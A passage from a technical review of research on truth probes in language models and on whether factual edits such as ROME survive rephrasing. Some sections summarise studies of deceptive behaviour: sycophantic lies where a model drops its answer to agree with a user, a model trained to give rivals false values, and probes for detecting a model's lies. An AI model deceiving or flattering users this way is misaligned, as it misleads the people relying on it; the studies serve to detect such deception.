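A probe trained on the two sentences without "not" could learn w = (1, 3), because the match between the names is the larger cue and always agrees with truth in those sentences. Its AUC is 1 on those sentences and 0 on the negated ones. A new probe trained on the negated sentences learns w = (1, −3) and has an AUC of 1 on them. The hidden states contained the truth throughout, so the failure to transfer came from the probe. Training on all four sentences would have put most of the weight on the truth column, which works for both kinds.

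If even a new probe trained on the new wording can't separate true statements from false ones, the fault is more likely to lie with the model. The hidden states the probe reads do not contain the difference in a form it can use, though the information could still be at another token or in another layer.

### Reversed scores on negated statements

The two-number example resembles a real dispute. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to recognise true statements from hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such networks failed on negated versions of the training statements. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found one direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and another that works for affirmative statements but gives the opposite result for negated ones. Their explanation is that a probe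 trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions.

Bürger and colleagues had analysed a single layer, but Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 1,594 affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the same number of negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Half of each set was true. From layer 4 onwards, the probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

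The balance between the two directions also shifted across these layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the hidden states, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the earlier two-direction account as describing a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how the model represents truth.

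They suggest that early probes pick up surface features such as whether a sentence is negated. But the presence of "not" alone cannot explain an AUC near 0, because every sentence in the negated set contains it. The probe must have responded to something that differs between "not in Australia" and "not in France", plausibly whether the city and country belong together. The model may compute this before combining it with "not".

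If that is right, the reversed scores are evidence for a shared representation. The model would represent the link between Paris and France the same way with and without "not", and only the link's effect on whether the sentence is true would change. That link matters more to the question of how models store facts than a general representation of truth does.

The same study includes a case where both transfer and separability fall short. A probe trained on claims about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A new probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so much of the shortfall came from transfer. The rest could arise even if the model correctly represents where every city is, because it may count poorly or the result of its counting may be hard to decode with a linear probe.

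### When the surrounding instructions change

Poulis and colleagues also kept the statements the same and changed the text around them. In one version, the prompt was only "The city of Paris is in France." In another, it was "Is the following correct?", then the statement, then "Answer:". They trained a separate probe on each version and compared the truth directions. For simple factual statements, the directions with and without the added text were almost at right angles.

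Yet the directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned. "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" gave much the same direction as "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?", although the first calls for "true" or "false" and the second for "yes" or "no". Rewording the instruction therefore changed the direction much less than adding one did.

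A control experiment helps explain the difference. When the researchers kept "Is the following correct?" but dropped the closing "Answer:", the truth direction stayed close to the one found without an instruction. Changing the colon to a full stop had little effect. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the instruction with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright.", the direction moved away from the original in most layers, though not as far as with a real instruction. So the large change seems to require both a request for a judgement and a cue to give it. After "Answer:", the model has to predict a verdict from the last hidden state, whereas after a plain statement it predicts whatever text might come next.

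These experiments reworded the instructions, not the facts, so they do not directly test paraphrases of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Directions at right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two probes can point in very different directions and still rank almost every statement alike if they differ only on features that hardly vary between statements.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured how much this matters. Ordinary cosine similarity between two truth directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. They then weighted each feature by how much it varies, using

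(wₐᵀ Σ w_b) / √[(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ)(w_bᵀ Σ w_b)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This version explained 98%. For example, take the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10), and suppose that the first feature has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.0001 and the two are uncorrelated. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, but the weighted one is 0.98. The probes look like opposites but would rank most statements the same way.

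Poulis and colleagues report only ordinary cosine similarity, so the near-right angles between their two probes don't by themselves show that the probes work differently. But when they applied the probes trained without an instruction to prompts with one, performance on simple factual statements dropped sharply, though only in certain layers. Adding the instruction therefore does change what a probe needs to read, but less uniformly than the angles suggest.

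### Does training on everything find a shared direction?

Ying and colleagues studied how probes transfer between five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. The probes mostly failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies.

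They argue that poor transfer does not rule out a general truth direction, because training on one domain may fail to find it. The same argument applies to wordings. If a probe trained on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" failed on "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", a direction that works for both might still exist.

A probe trained on several wordings can also succeed when the model represents truth differently in each, so its success doesn't establish that the representation is shared. Suppose true statements in one wording lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while in another wording they lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the first wording gives every statement in the second a score of 0, for an AUC of 0.5. A probe trained on both can use w = (1, 1), which separates true from false perfectly in each wording by adding two unrelated features. To rule this out, researchers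 would have to leave one wording out of the training data and test the probe on it.

Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results. A direction that predicts truth in all their domains may be a combination of directions that each work in only one, and the model itself may not use the combination. They found the general directions first, then removed them and found the domain-specific ones. To see which kind affected the model's answers, they added directions of each kind to the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Most domain-specific directions widened the gap slightly, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

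The effects were small, and the questions were all factual, which favoured directions found from factual data. The training data for the general direction also included sycophancy. Still, the results give a reason not to assume that a probe's direction is a component of the model. A probe may find a combination of features that predicts truth across wordings even if the model never uses that combination to produce an answer.

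### What the training labels leave open

Adding more kinds of statement helps because the labels in a narrow dataset often fit several explanations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a simple game. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the false one.

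For allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A truth probe trained only on allies gets the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so we can't tell from that data which of the two it detects. For rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the labels turns an AUC of a into 1 − a, so a probe that scores 0.1 on rivals as a detector of truth scores 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

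Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always gave rivals the wrong value. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The true value was therefore still present, and the first probe's failure does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing allies and rivals.

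Plain factual statements have the same weakness. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true, its names belong together, and its last word is a likely continuation. A probe could rely on any of these. Bürger and colleagues had found that negated statements separate truth from the match between names, and Jayabahu notes the parallel. Rewordings such as "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" could also separate truth from how well the city fits as the last word, because the city now comes first.

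Training a new probe for each condition does not always solve the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. New probes, each fitted to one variant's ally prompts, had AUCs on rival prompts ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted under a reference instruction and applied unchanged had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, both probes were perfect on held-out ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. The model's weights and hidden states were identical in that comparison, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

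New probes sometimes do better than unchanged ones. In another task, where the model had to infer the secret value by comparing two quantities, probes carried over from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while new ones reached 1.000. Researchers who want to compare wordings should therefore report results for both kinds of probe. The game provides little evidence about stored facts, because in its main version the prompt states the value and the model only has to retain it.

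### Probes retrained on altered statements

Most of the studies above test whether a trained probe still works on new data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) mainly tested separability instead. They argue that transfer reveals little about how generally a model can use its knowledge, so they trained and tested new probes on each altered version of their statements.

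They tested ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple claims about topics such as cities and animals, MMLU covers school and professional exams, OpenBookQA requires some scientific reasoning, and TruthfulQA concerns common misconceptions. They made statements from the last three by joining each question to one of its possible answers.

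The study used three methods to separate true statements from false ones. Two were probes on the last token's hidden state, one linear and the other a small neural network. The third, P(True), uses the model's output. It prompts the model with six worked examples and then a question on whether a statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. The study covers more than 2,000 probes in total.

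To measure how unfamiliar an altered statement is, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. For a statement of N tokens, it is

exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. As a check, the researchers counted how often short sequences from the statements appeared in OLMo's public training data. Statements whose sequences appeared more often tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

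The following table shows the alterations and how they affected the neural-network probe for Llama 3.1 8B on True-False.

| Alteration | Perplexity | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One to five character changes (typos) | Rises | Falls in line with perplexity |
| Stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters | Rises | Falls in line with perplexity |
| Unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | Rises | Falls in line with perplexity |
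| Machine translation into French or Spanish | Hardly changes | Falls more sharply |
| Negation | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

The negation result is the clearest evidence that the probe is at fault. A probe trained on negated statements tells true from false among them as well as a probe trained on the original statements does among the originals, so earlier probes failed on negation because of what they had learned. The linear probe gave the same result. P(True) did noticeably worse on negated statements, even though the hidden states still distinguished true from false.

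For each model and dataset, Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUC as perplexity increased. A more negative slope means that separability falls faster. These are the slopes for the neural-network probe:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU, 11 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
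| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Almost all the slopes are negative, which supports the general finding that separability falls as the altered text becomes less predictable. The sizes of the slopes are harder to compare. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but in a regression with one predictor a standardised slope equals the correlation, which can't be below −1. Some of the slopes are below −1, so they must be on some other scale. If that scale depends on each model's range of perplexity, the same fall in AUC would look steeper in a model whose perplexity varied less.

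It is therefore too early to conclude that the 70-billion-parameter Llama has the least robust knowledge. With P(True), its slope on True-False was −0.37, flatter than the 8-billion-parameter model's −0.64. A flat slope can also mislead, because a probe that starts close to chance has little room to fall. The researchers therefore excluded the smallest Llama, which had a starting AUC of 0.59 on True-False, from their comparison of sizes.

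The paper gives a second MMLU slope for Llama 3.1 8B with the same probe, −0.53 instead of −1.76. The choice of topics probably explains the difference. The steeper slope comes from 11 topics, while the later analyses by topic used all 57. Three of the 11 are school history subjects with unusually long texts. They have three of the four steepest slopes of any topic (−1.80 to −2.04), and they carry much more weight in the smaller set.

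The −0.53 comes from a comparison of all the questions with those the model answered correctly in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Separability was higher for the correctly answered questions but fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67. So a correct answer to the original wording did not guarantee a representation that could withstand the alterations.

### Unfamiliar wording or damaged text?

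Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on a statement's resemblance to their training text and learn shallow representations of knowledge. If so, the model would be at fault, and the result would favour the wording-bound hypothesis. But the alterations are poor substitutes for paraphrases. The researchers acknowledge that some are unnatural, and that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar enough to the model.

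A probe may fail on a typo because the model doesn't recognise the subject, even if it has stored the fact. In the usual account of recall, early MLP blocks gather information about a subject at the last token of its name. Misspelling "Eiffel" can split the name into different tokens, so the model may fail to identify the tower and never retrieve the fact. To test this explanation, researchers could compare typos in the subject's name with typos elsewhere, or check whether the model can still correct the name.

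Unusual word order is closer to a paraphrase, since it keeps the same words. But it can change which word comes last, and the probes read only the last token. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer for each probe using the unaltered statements, then used that layer for the altered ones. If the model needs a few more layers to process an unusual sentence, its truth might be readable only in a later layer. Testing every layer and several tokens would show whether the information had disappeared or moved.

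High perplexity doesn't show whether text is unfamiliar or damaged either, because stray punctuation makes a sentence both less common and harder to read. Familiarity also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since translation reduced separability without raising perplexity, and MMLU topics with lower perplexity were not reliably more robust. These changes can weaken the difference between true and false statements in the hidden states that the probes read, but the evidence doesn't show whether an ordinary rewording, with correct spelling and natural grammar, would do the same.

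### Truth probes on ordinary paraphrases

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared natural rewordings of a question used to detect lies. After a model gave an answer, they asked it whether it had lied, whether it had been honest or whether its answer had been truthful, and trained a probe on the token where it replied "yes" or "no". Across about 30 open models, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82 for the question about lying and 0.79 for each of the other two.

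Each question had its own probe, so these figures measure how well lies can be separated from honest answers after each question. They suggest that information about lying is roughly equally available after each one, at least for a typical model. Individual models varied more. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.87 when the question was about lying but 0.73 when it was about honesty, while Gemma 2 9B did best with the question about truthfulness. Some of this variation may come from setting a separate threshold for each probe. The study reworded only the follow-up question, not the fact that the model might have lied about.

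Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, did reword the facts. They trained a small neural network on hidden states from 54,000 statements, half true and half with a wrong object, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". They tested eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families. For each test statement, another language model wrote ten paraphrases, and an automatic check removed those that changed the meaning, leaving about eight. For example, "The Munsters was originally aired on Bravo network" became "Bravo was the first network to air The Munsters".

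The researchers applied the probe to the paraphrases without retraining it, so this is a transfer test. They built ten reworded test sets, each with one paraphrase per statement, and measured performance with AUPRC, a score similar to AUC that is about 0.5 for guessing on this data. The score was stable, varying by at most 5% to 10% between sets. A related probe, which predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, was somewhat less stable, but the standard deviation of its score was still no more than 3 percentage points.

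Scores for individual facts were much less steady. Many facts received almost the same score under every paraphrase, but for many others the standard deviation between paraphrases reached 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means roughly half the wordings scored near 0 and the other half near 1. The overall result can stay the same because a wording that lowers the score of one true statement may raise the score of another. Gains and losses cancelled out in a similar way in GPT-4.1's average accuracy.

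Mahaut and colleagues take the unstable scores as a sign that how a model encodes a fact sometimes depends on the wording. The stable overall result, however, is good evidence that the truth direction, or its counterpart in a non-linear probe, is not tied to one sentence pattern. If it were, the probe should have done much worse on some sets of paraphrases. The instability therefore concerns particular facts, and the study does not show whether the model or the probe causes it.

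One reason is that the probe's score can exaggerate a small change in the hidden state. When a probe has large weights, a slight shift along the truth direction can move the number inside σ from 3 to −3, which drops the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. The probe may also have picked up cues from its training sentences that some paraphrases lack, like the match between names in the two-number example.

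The paraphrases may also be partly at fault. One paraphrase of "Michie Mee is a actress by profession" was "Michie Mee is an artist who acts for a living", which adds that she is an artist, so a change in the score would be reasonable. Mahaut and colleagues also give no baseline for how much a fact's score varies when the same probe is retrained from a different random start.

The study's harder transfer tests support the same conclusion as its paraphrase tests. When the researchers put new facts into the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]", the probe's AUPRC fell by 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the model, but remained between 0.59 and 0.81. This test changed both the facts and the wording, so either could have caused the fall. The English-trained probe scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on French translations of the original test statements, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 in English.

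Both studies found some loss with translated statements, but Haller and colleagues found a sharper fall than Mahaut and colleagues, even after retraining. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different models, statements and translation systems. Mahaut and colleagues checked 100 of their translations by hand and found almost no errors, but poor translations could account for part of the larger fall in Haller and colleagues' study.

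To tell whether the probe or the model is at fault for a particular fact, researchers would need to run both tests on the same paraphrases. They could train one probe on several wordings and test it on a new wording and new facts, then train a second probe on that new wording alone. If the second probe scored the fact correctly where the first had failed, the first probe would probably be at fault. If both probes failed at every layer and token, the model would probably be at fault. None of these studies does this for ordinary paraphrases, or checks whether the facts with unstable probe scores are the ones the model answers inconsistently.

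## Why does an edited fact sometimes fail to hold when the question is rephrased?

Editing changes a model's weights, while probing only reads its hidden states. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". If the model stores the tower's location once, it should now answer "Rome" however the question is worded. In practice, the old answer often returns when the question is rephrased. This may be evidence that the model stores the location more than once, depending on how the editing method changes the weights.

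### An MLP block as a store of keys and values

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their causal traces had pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They then tested whether they could replace a fact by changing the weights of just one of those blocks.

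ROME treats an MLP block, W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, as a lookup. The inner part, k = σ(W₁h + b₁), is the key. Multiplying the key by W₂ (just W from here on) gives a value, v = Wk, which the model adds to the hidden state. At "Tower", the value might include the information that the tower is in Paris. We can ignore b₂ here because it is the same for every key.

One matrix W can hold many pairs of keys and values. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of V are their values, ROME assumes that W minimizes the squared error between WK and V. Unlike the theory of knowledge neurons, this account doesn't require any single neuron to hold a fact. Because multiplication by W is linear, similar keys produce similar values, so changing the value for one key will partly change the values for similar keys.

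### How an edit spreads to other keys

To change the tower's location to Rome, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on several short random texts that end in "The Eiffel Tower" and averages the keys at "Tower" in one layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). The average is k\*.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
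3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. The original W satisfies WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Up to a scaling factor, C is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The new matrix Ŵ has to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* as well. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

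Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

It follows that for any other key k′, the block's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first bracketed term is the full change that the edited key receives. The fraction after it is the share of that change that reaches k′.

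In an example where keys have only two numbers, C is the identity matrix, and k\* = (1, 0), the share is the first number in k′. A wording with the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the change, and one with the key (0.2, 0.98) receives 20%.

An edit changes the model's answer only if it shifts the balance by more than the original answer's lead. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 6 points under both wordings, and the full edit would shift the balance toward "Rome" by 10. If later layers pass the change on in proportion to how much of the edit reaches each wording, the first wording might shift by 8 points and the second by 2. The model would then answer "Rome" to the first and still answer "Paris" to the second. An edit can therefore seem to work completely for one wording and not at all for another, even though it reached both.

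The matrix C gives less weight to features that most keys share. Let k\* = (1, 1), and suppose that the first number is large in almost all text, so that its average square is 9, while the second has an average square of 1. A key of (1, 0), which matches k\* only in the common feature, receives 10% of the change, compared with 50% if C were the identity. This protects unrelated facts, but two wordings must then share something fairly specific to the subject for an edit made with one to apply to the other.

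### Wordings that share a key

ROME reads the key at the subject's last token. "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" have identical hidden states there, so they share a key and an edit has the same effect at that token under both wordings. Some success on paraphrases is therefore built into the method, though the edit could still fail under the second wording if later attention heads didn't extract the new city. "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" is a harder test, because the words before the subject can change the key.

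Test sets differ a great deal in this respect. The table shows one example from each of three sets. The zsRE and CounterFact examples are taken from *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026). zsRE is a set of factual questions, and Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits that replace true facts with false ones. The third example is from QAEdit, which Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled from ordinary question-answering datasets for *The Mirage of Model Editing*.

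| Dataset | Edited wording | Rephrasing | Text before the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | What university did Watts Humphrey take part in? | Identical |
| CounterFact | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | (unrelated text) Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | Different, with unrelated text added |
| QAEdit | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Different |

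CounterFact has 21,919 records, most with two paraphrases based on ParaRel's sentence patterns. By design, the paraphrases put unrelated text before the reworded prompt (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*). The text before the subject therefore changes, and the key usually changes with it. But much of that change is unrelated to how the prompt expresses the fact, and ROME accounts for it by averaging the key over random opening texts. When Meng and colleagues left out the random texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. A high paraphrase score on CounterFact is therefore mainly evidence that an edit survives a change of context, and weaker evidence that it survives a rewording of the question.

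A single edit does not cover reversed questions. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. For the lookup, the subject of the second sentence is Seattle, so the key is different.

### What counts as success on a paraphrase

A paraphrase score is the share of rephrased prompts on which an edit succeeds, but researchers define success in two main ways. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more likely than the old one. On zsRE, the new answer had to be the model's top choice. If an edit is meant to change "Paris" to "Rome", and the edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.03, "Paris" 0.02 and "France" 0.40, the edit passes the CounterFact test but fails the zsRE one.

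In 2022, ROME scored 96.4% on the easier paraphrase test in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J. The test is lenient enough that the unedited models already passed on 24.7% and 18.6% of paraphrases, respectively. ROME also did well on paraphrases in zsRE, though not as well as two methods trained on that dataset.

Yang, Sun and colleagues showed how much the testing method had influenced later results. Many evaluations used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each new one. If the target is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong name, the test still feeds it "Horacio" and gives credit if "Coppola" comes next. These evaluations also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have added. In the researchers' more realistic test, the model wrote freely until it stopped, and another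 language model judged the answer.

Success on rephrased questions fell from 79% to 40% on zsRE, from 41% to 28% on CounterFact and from 78% to 35% on QAEdit, averaged over six editing methods and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But these averages exaggerate the problem with rephrasing, since two of the methods, GRACE and WISE, did badly even on the edited wording, mostly because the models added wrong information after giving the right answer.

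Methods whose edits usually worked on the original wording are more informative. These are the realistic results for Llama-3-8b, with the edited wording first and the rephrasing second. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (corrected version) | 82%, 79% | 88%, 49% | 69%, 57% |
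| MEMIT | 80%, 78% | 88%, 56% | 65%, 57% |
| FT-M | 71%, 70% | 92%, 61% | 56%, 58% |

The loss is small on zsRE, where at least some rephrasings leave the text before the subject unchanged, and large on CounterFact, where unrelated text comes first. The account of keys predicts this pattern for ROME. But FT-M shows nearly the same pattern without choosing a key, so the key can't be the whole explanation. CounterFact's prompts are also unfinished sentences that a model may continue in several sensible ways, so a failure there is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to a direct question. This may also be why ROME scored higher on rephrased CounterFact prompts in the realistic test (49%) than under teacher forcing (42%), since a model that writes freely can reach the answer after a few other words.

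*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the model writes up to 50 tokens that must include the new answer and not the old one. This catches edited models that start with the new answer and later revert. One of its paraphrases changes "Tim Cook, who works for" to "Tim Cook, who is employed by", so here too the text up to the subject is the same.

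Edits still succeed less often on rephrased prompts in newer systems. Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 68.5-billion-parameter model. MoEEdit, a 2026 method that changes MLP weights, succeeded on 99.1% of the edited CounterFact prompts but only 67.1% of the paraphrases, even by the easier test. Some of the failures may come from so many edits interfering with each other. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that average success in their realistic test fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

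### Edits to a memory with exact addresses

In an ordinary transformer, researchers can't easily see which stored entries a wording uses. Two studies from 2026 used models where they can. These models add an n-gram memory to the usual layers, which is a large table of vectors that the model looks up by the exact sequence of the last few tokens. Researchers can write a fact into the table and know in advance which wordings will retrieve it. The results carry over to ordinary transformers only by analogy, because an MLP key can match an input partially, while a sequence of tokens either matches a table entry or doesn't.

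Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, used such a memory to store personal facts. One test, on a model with 178 million parameters, covered two facts about a user and two about companies, with five wordings each. Li first wrote each fact under a single wording, such as "My doctor's name is Dr.", and then tried all five. The model's top choice was correct for 10 of the 20 prompts. Four of those 10 were the wordings Li had used to write the facts, so the model was correct on 6 of the 16 rewordings.

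The endings of the prompts explain many of the results. "My doctor is Dr." and "My GP is Dr." both worked, and they end in the same two tokens as the original. The right name ranked only 55th after "Who is my doctor? Dr.", which has the same last word but a different one before it. After Li wrote a fact under "My favorite spice is", the right spice ranked 1,400th for "I love the spice". A few prompts worked without a matching ending, such as "Globex starts work at", perhaps because the model could have predicted a typical opening hour anyway.

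Li then wrote each fact under all five wordings, and all 20 prompts worked. This shows that the failures came from missing entries, not from difficulty understanding the questions. It isn't evidence that the model generalises to new paraphrases, because the model had an entry for every wording in the test.

Cai and colleagues tested their editing method on wordings they had not used for editing. The method has the model write four paraphrases of each fact. It then finds a change that produces the new answer for all four and works out how to divide that change among the table entries the paraphrases use. It makes smaller changes to entries that unrelated text often uses.

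After 2,000 edits, the researchers tested 4,000 held-out paraphrases from CounterFact. Only 78 of them (1.95%) failed to activate any entry that the method had updated for that fact, but those 78 accounted for 50.36% of all failures. Among the other paraphrases, the edit succeeded at least 97% of the time. Few prompts missed the updated entries, probably because the end of a subject's name, when the name has several tokens, forms the same short sequence whatever comes before it.

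Adding four generated paraphrases to the original wording during editing raised the method's success rate on held-out paraphrases from 75.0% to 97.0%. On zsRE, which requires the correct token to rank first but supplies the earlier tokens of the answer, the score rose from 83.4% to 93.7%. With the same paraphrases, however, MoEEdit's score on rephrased CounterFact prompts fell from 67.1% to 59.8%. Giving an editing method more wordings is therefore not enough unless it can find a change that suits all of them.

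A model that writes out its reasoning may sometimes retrieve an edited fact by rewording the question. Cai and colleagues tested questions that depend on two or more facts, such as who is head of state in a football manager's country of citizenship. On two-step questions, accuracy with one editing method was 9.5% when the model answered directly and 36.9% when it reasoned first. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning contains the token sequences that activate the edits. But these questions also test whether the model can combine facts, and reasoning made results worse for several other editing methods, including MoEEdit.

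### Does a missed paraphrase reveal a separate copy?

A missed paraphrase alone doesn't show whether the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each wording. If it does, the edit may have replaced only the copy that one wording uses, and the rephrased question retrieved another that still contained "Paris". The model could also have only one copy, and the edit was too narrow to change the answer to the rephrased question.

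In Li's experiment, two of the edited facts were a user's doctor and favourite spice. The model could not have learned these in training, so it had no earlier copies to retrieve when a rephrased question failed. Those questions failed because the edit wrote the facts in too few places.

Comparisons between editing methods also suggest that an edit can fail on paraphrases because of how it was made. In GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move, succeeded on 99.1% of the edited CounterFact prompts but only 48.7% of the paraphrases, while ROME reached 96.4% on the paraphrases. Both methods started from the same model, with the same facts stored in the same way, so the difference must come from how they changed the weights. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After constrained fine-tuning, the model wrote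 in one context that he had worked on vaccines and in another that he had discovered radium. After ROME, it described him as a medical researcher in both. *AnyEdit* (2025) similarly reports that success on paraphrased questions depends heavily on the method, with MEMIT among the weaker ones.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that an edit request specifies only what the model should output after one piece of text. For example, a request to answer "Rome" after "is located in the city of" doesn't by itself specify what the model should output after "Which city is home to". Many different models satisfy the same request but can give different outputs for any other prompt. Which one researchers get depends on the editing method, including details such as the layer it changes and how long it runs.

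The formula for ROME shows how an edit can miss a paraphrase even if the model has a single record that both wordings use. Suppose the record of the tower's location responds only to the first number in a key. Two wordings have the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), so both retrieve "Paris" equally strongly. If researchers edit the fact with the first key and C is the identity, the share that reaches the second wording is

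(0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.28

Only 28% of the change reaches the second wording, because the edit depends on the whole key, including the part that reflects the wording and plays no role in retrieving the fact. An edit made with the second key would likewise deliver only 28% of the change to the first wording. An edit made with the average of the two keys, (0.8, 0), delivers 100% of the change to both, which is a simple reason why averaging over several contexts or wordings can help.

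Failures in both directions therefore don't prove that the model has two records of the fact either. This weakens the evidence for separate mechanisms from the edits by van Adrichem and colleagues, which changed either a model's stated year or its choice of tense but not both. Their finding that the two tasks depended on different hidden states is unaffected because it doesn't rely on editing. The replacement edits by Chen and colleagues worked far better under the wording used to choose the neurons, but that result is ambiguous in the same way as an edit that fails on a paraphrase.

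Measuring how much of the edit's effect carries over to each rephrased question that fails would help explain the failure. If little carries over, the failure reveals little about how the model stored the original fact. If nearly all of it carries over and the model still gives the old answer, "Paris", then something else in the model must support that answer, or a later step must have failed to use the new one.

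### Does a successful edit reveal where the fact was?

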